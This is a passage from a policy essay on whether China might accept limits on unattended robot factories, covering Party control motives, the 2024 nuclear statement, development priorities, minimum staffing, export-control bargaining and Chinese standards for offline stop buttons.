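Chinese leaders' views may still be forming. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the leadership had not made up its mind. Xi has since referred directly to loss of control, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes as new. If leaders' views can change that much in a few months, it is too early to conclude that China would refuse limits that nobody has yet proposed to it.

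### What the Party wants to control

The Party has a stronger reason than most governments to fear machines that nobody can stop. Sheehan and Singer say one of its worries is that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. A leadership that closely supervises newspapers, companies and the army is unlikely to want power stations that it might not be able to control.

This motive would support some agreements much better than others. It favours local stops and trained operators, because both help the state keep command of machines in an emergency. It doesn't favour keeping human workers for their own sake. Workers can strike or protest, and a government that values order might well prefer a factory that its owner can run from an office. The Party loses no control by replacing people with machines as long as the machines obey. It would have to worry if they stopped obeying, but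 its officials have so far discussed that danger in relation to software.

The 2024 nuclear statement is encouraging for similar reasons. Two rivals that did not trust each other agreed that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Little more had followed by May 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The promise was also easy to make, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a computer. The best way to use the precedent would be to look for other kinds of authority that both governments already want to keep. Final command of the national grid is probably one, but neither government has claimed the right to decide how many robots a factory may keep.

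### The price of keeping people

China's leaders put development first, which is the most serious objection to all but the mildest limits. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks "in both rhetoric and practice". Even when officials discuss safety, they tend to assume growth. CAICT (2026) writes that the industry will develop well only if it builds a "safety core" into its "development flywheel". Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Premier Li Qiang said in 2025 that embodied AI could transform the economy, though he also acknowledged widespread concern about AI's risks.

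Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar, denies that safety and innovation conflict. Wen told state television that without safety, innovation could become "a potentially destructive force" (China Daily), so regulators should raise safety requirements as risks rise and relax them when risks are low. This is a good argument for stop buttons but a weaker one for the approval rule, because a plant that had run for a year without an accident would look low-risk and qualify for lighter supervision just as it was becoming independent of people.

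Chinese regulators also like to let companies make mistakes and correct them in trials known as sandboxes. Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped draft the Framework, told CCTV that China uses them to leave space for errors in AI innovation. This method suits a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn, but it suits a self-expanding plant only while people can still shut the trial down.

The ageing workforce strengthens the economic case. China will have fewer people of working age and more who need care, and Sheehan and Singer list ageing among the problems China hopes AI will help solve. A limit that left factories short of labour would fail domestically, even if China's diplomats had signed it.

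But an ageing country needs factories with few workers rather than none. Suppose the hypothetical plant would have employed 500 people without robots. If it keeps 20 technicians who know how to install controllers and restart the line, it still needs 96 percent fewer workers. Those technicians cost little compared with the whole plant, and keeping them preserves most of the ability to stop it. This is the best answer to the argument from development, and it applies equally to an American factory.

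Competition could undermine a minimum staffing rule for robot factories. If a rival plant runs with no technicians and sells its robots even slightly more cheaply, the first company will want to do the same. The rule would therefore be easier to keep if both countries adopted it. The required staff would also need real jobs in the plant, because a company could otherwise meet the head count with people who do no work and have no ability to stop the machines.

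### Who proposes the limit

China would react with hostility if an American president asked it to build fewer robots. It leads in the number of robots, just as America leads in advanced chips. Chinese commentators saw even Amodei's call for slower AI as an attempt to keep their country behind. Beijing already treats technology restrictions as a safety problem. In the Framework, TC260 complains that certain countries use export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" cut off the global AI supply chain.

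The complaint could be an obstacle or the start of a bargain. If Washington wanted limits on unattended factories, Beijing could ask for looser chip controls in return, so that each country gave up some of its advantage. American officials would probably refuse, because they value their lead in chips more than any limit on Chinese factories. They tightened the controls again just before the Shenzhen summit. More chips would also help China build more capable robots, which would partly offset the limits on its factories.

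Dong points out that Chinese pledges do little to reassure Washington when outsiders cannot check them, just as Beijing distrusts American safety tests. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) are more hopeful, writing after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". Even if they are right about AI in general, the prospects may be less promising for robots, where China has more to lose.

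Limits would have a better chance if China proposed them. It could present requirements for local stop controls or trained operators as protection for workers and hospitals, without mentioning a slowdown, and offer them through WAICO to countries that buy its machines. Developing countries that import whole factories from China have an interest in being able to run and stop them without Chinese help.

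China could also set limits without any agreement. Its regulators are already writing mandatory rules for agents and a system of standards for humanoids. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese AI standards to have global effects because so much AI development happens in China. Chinese companies also lead in humanoid shipments. If a mandatory Chinese standard required every robot to have a stop that works offline and that only a person can reset, manufacturers might find it cheaper to sell the same design abroad than to make a second version without the stop.
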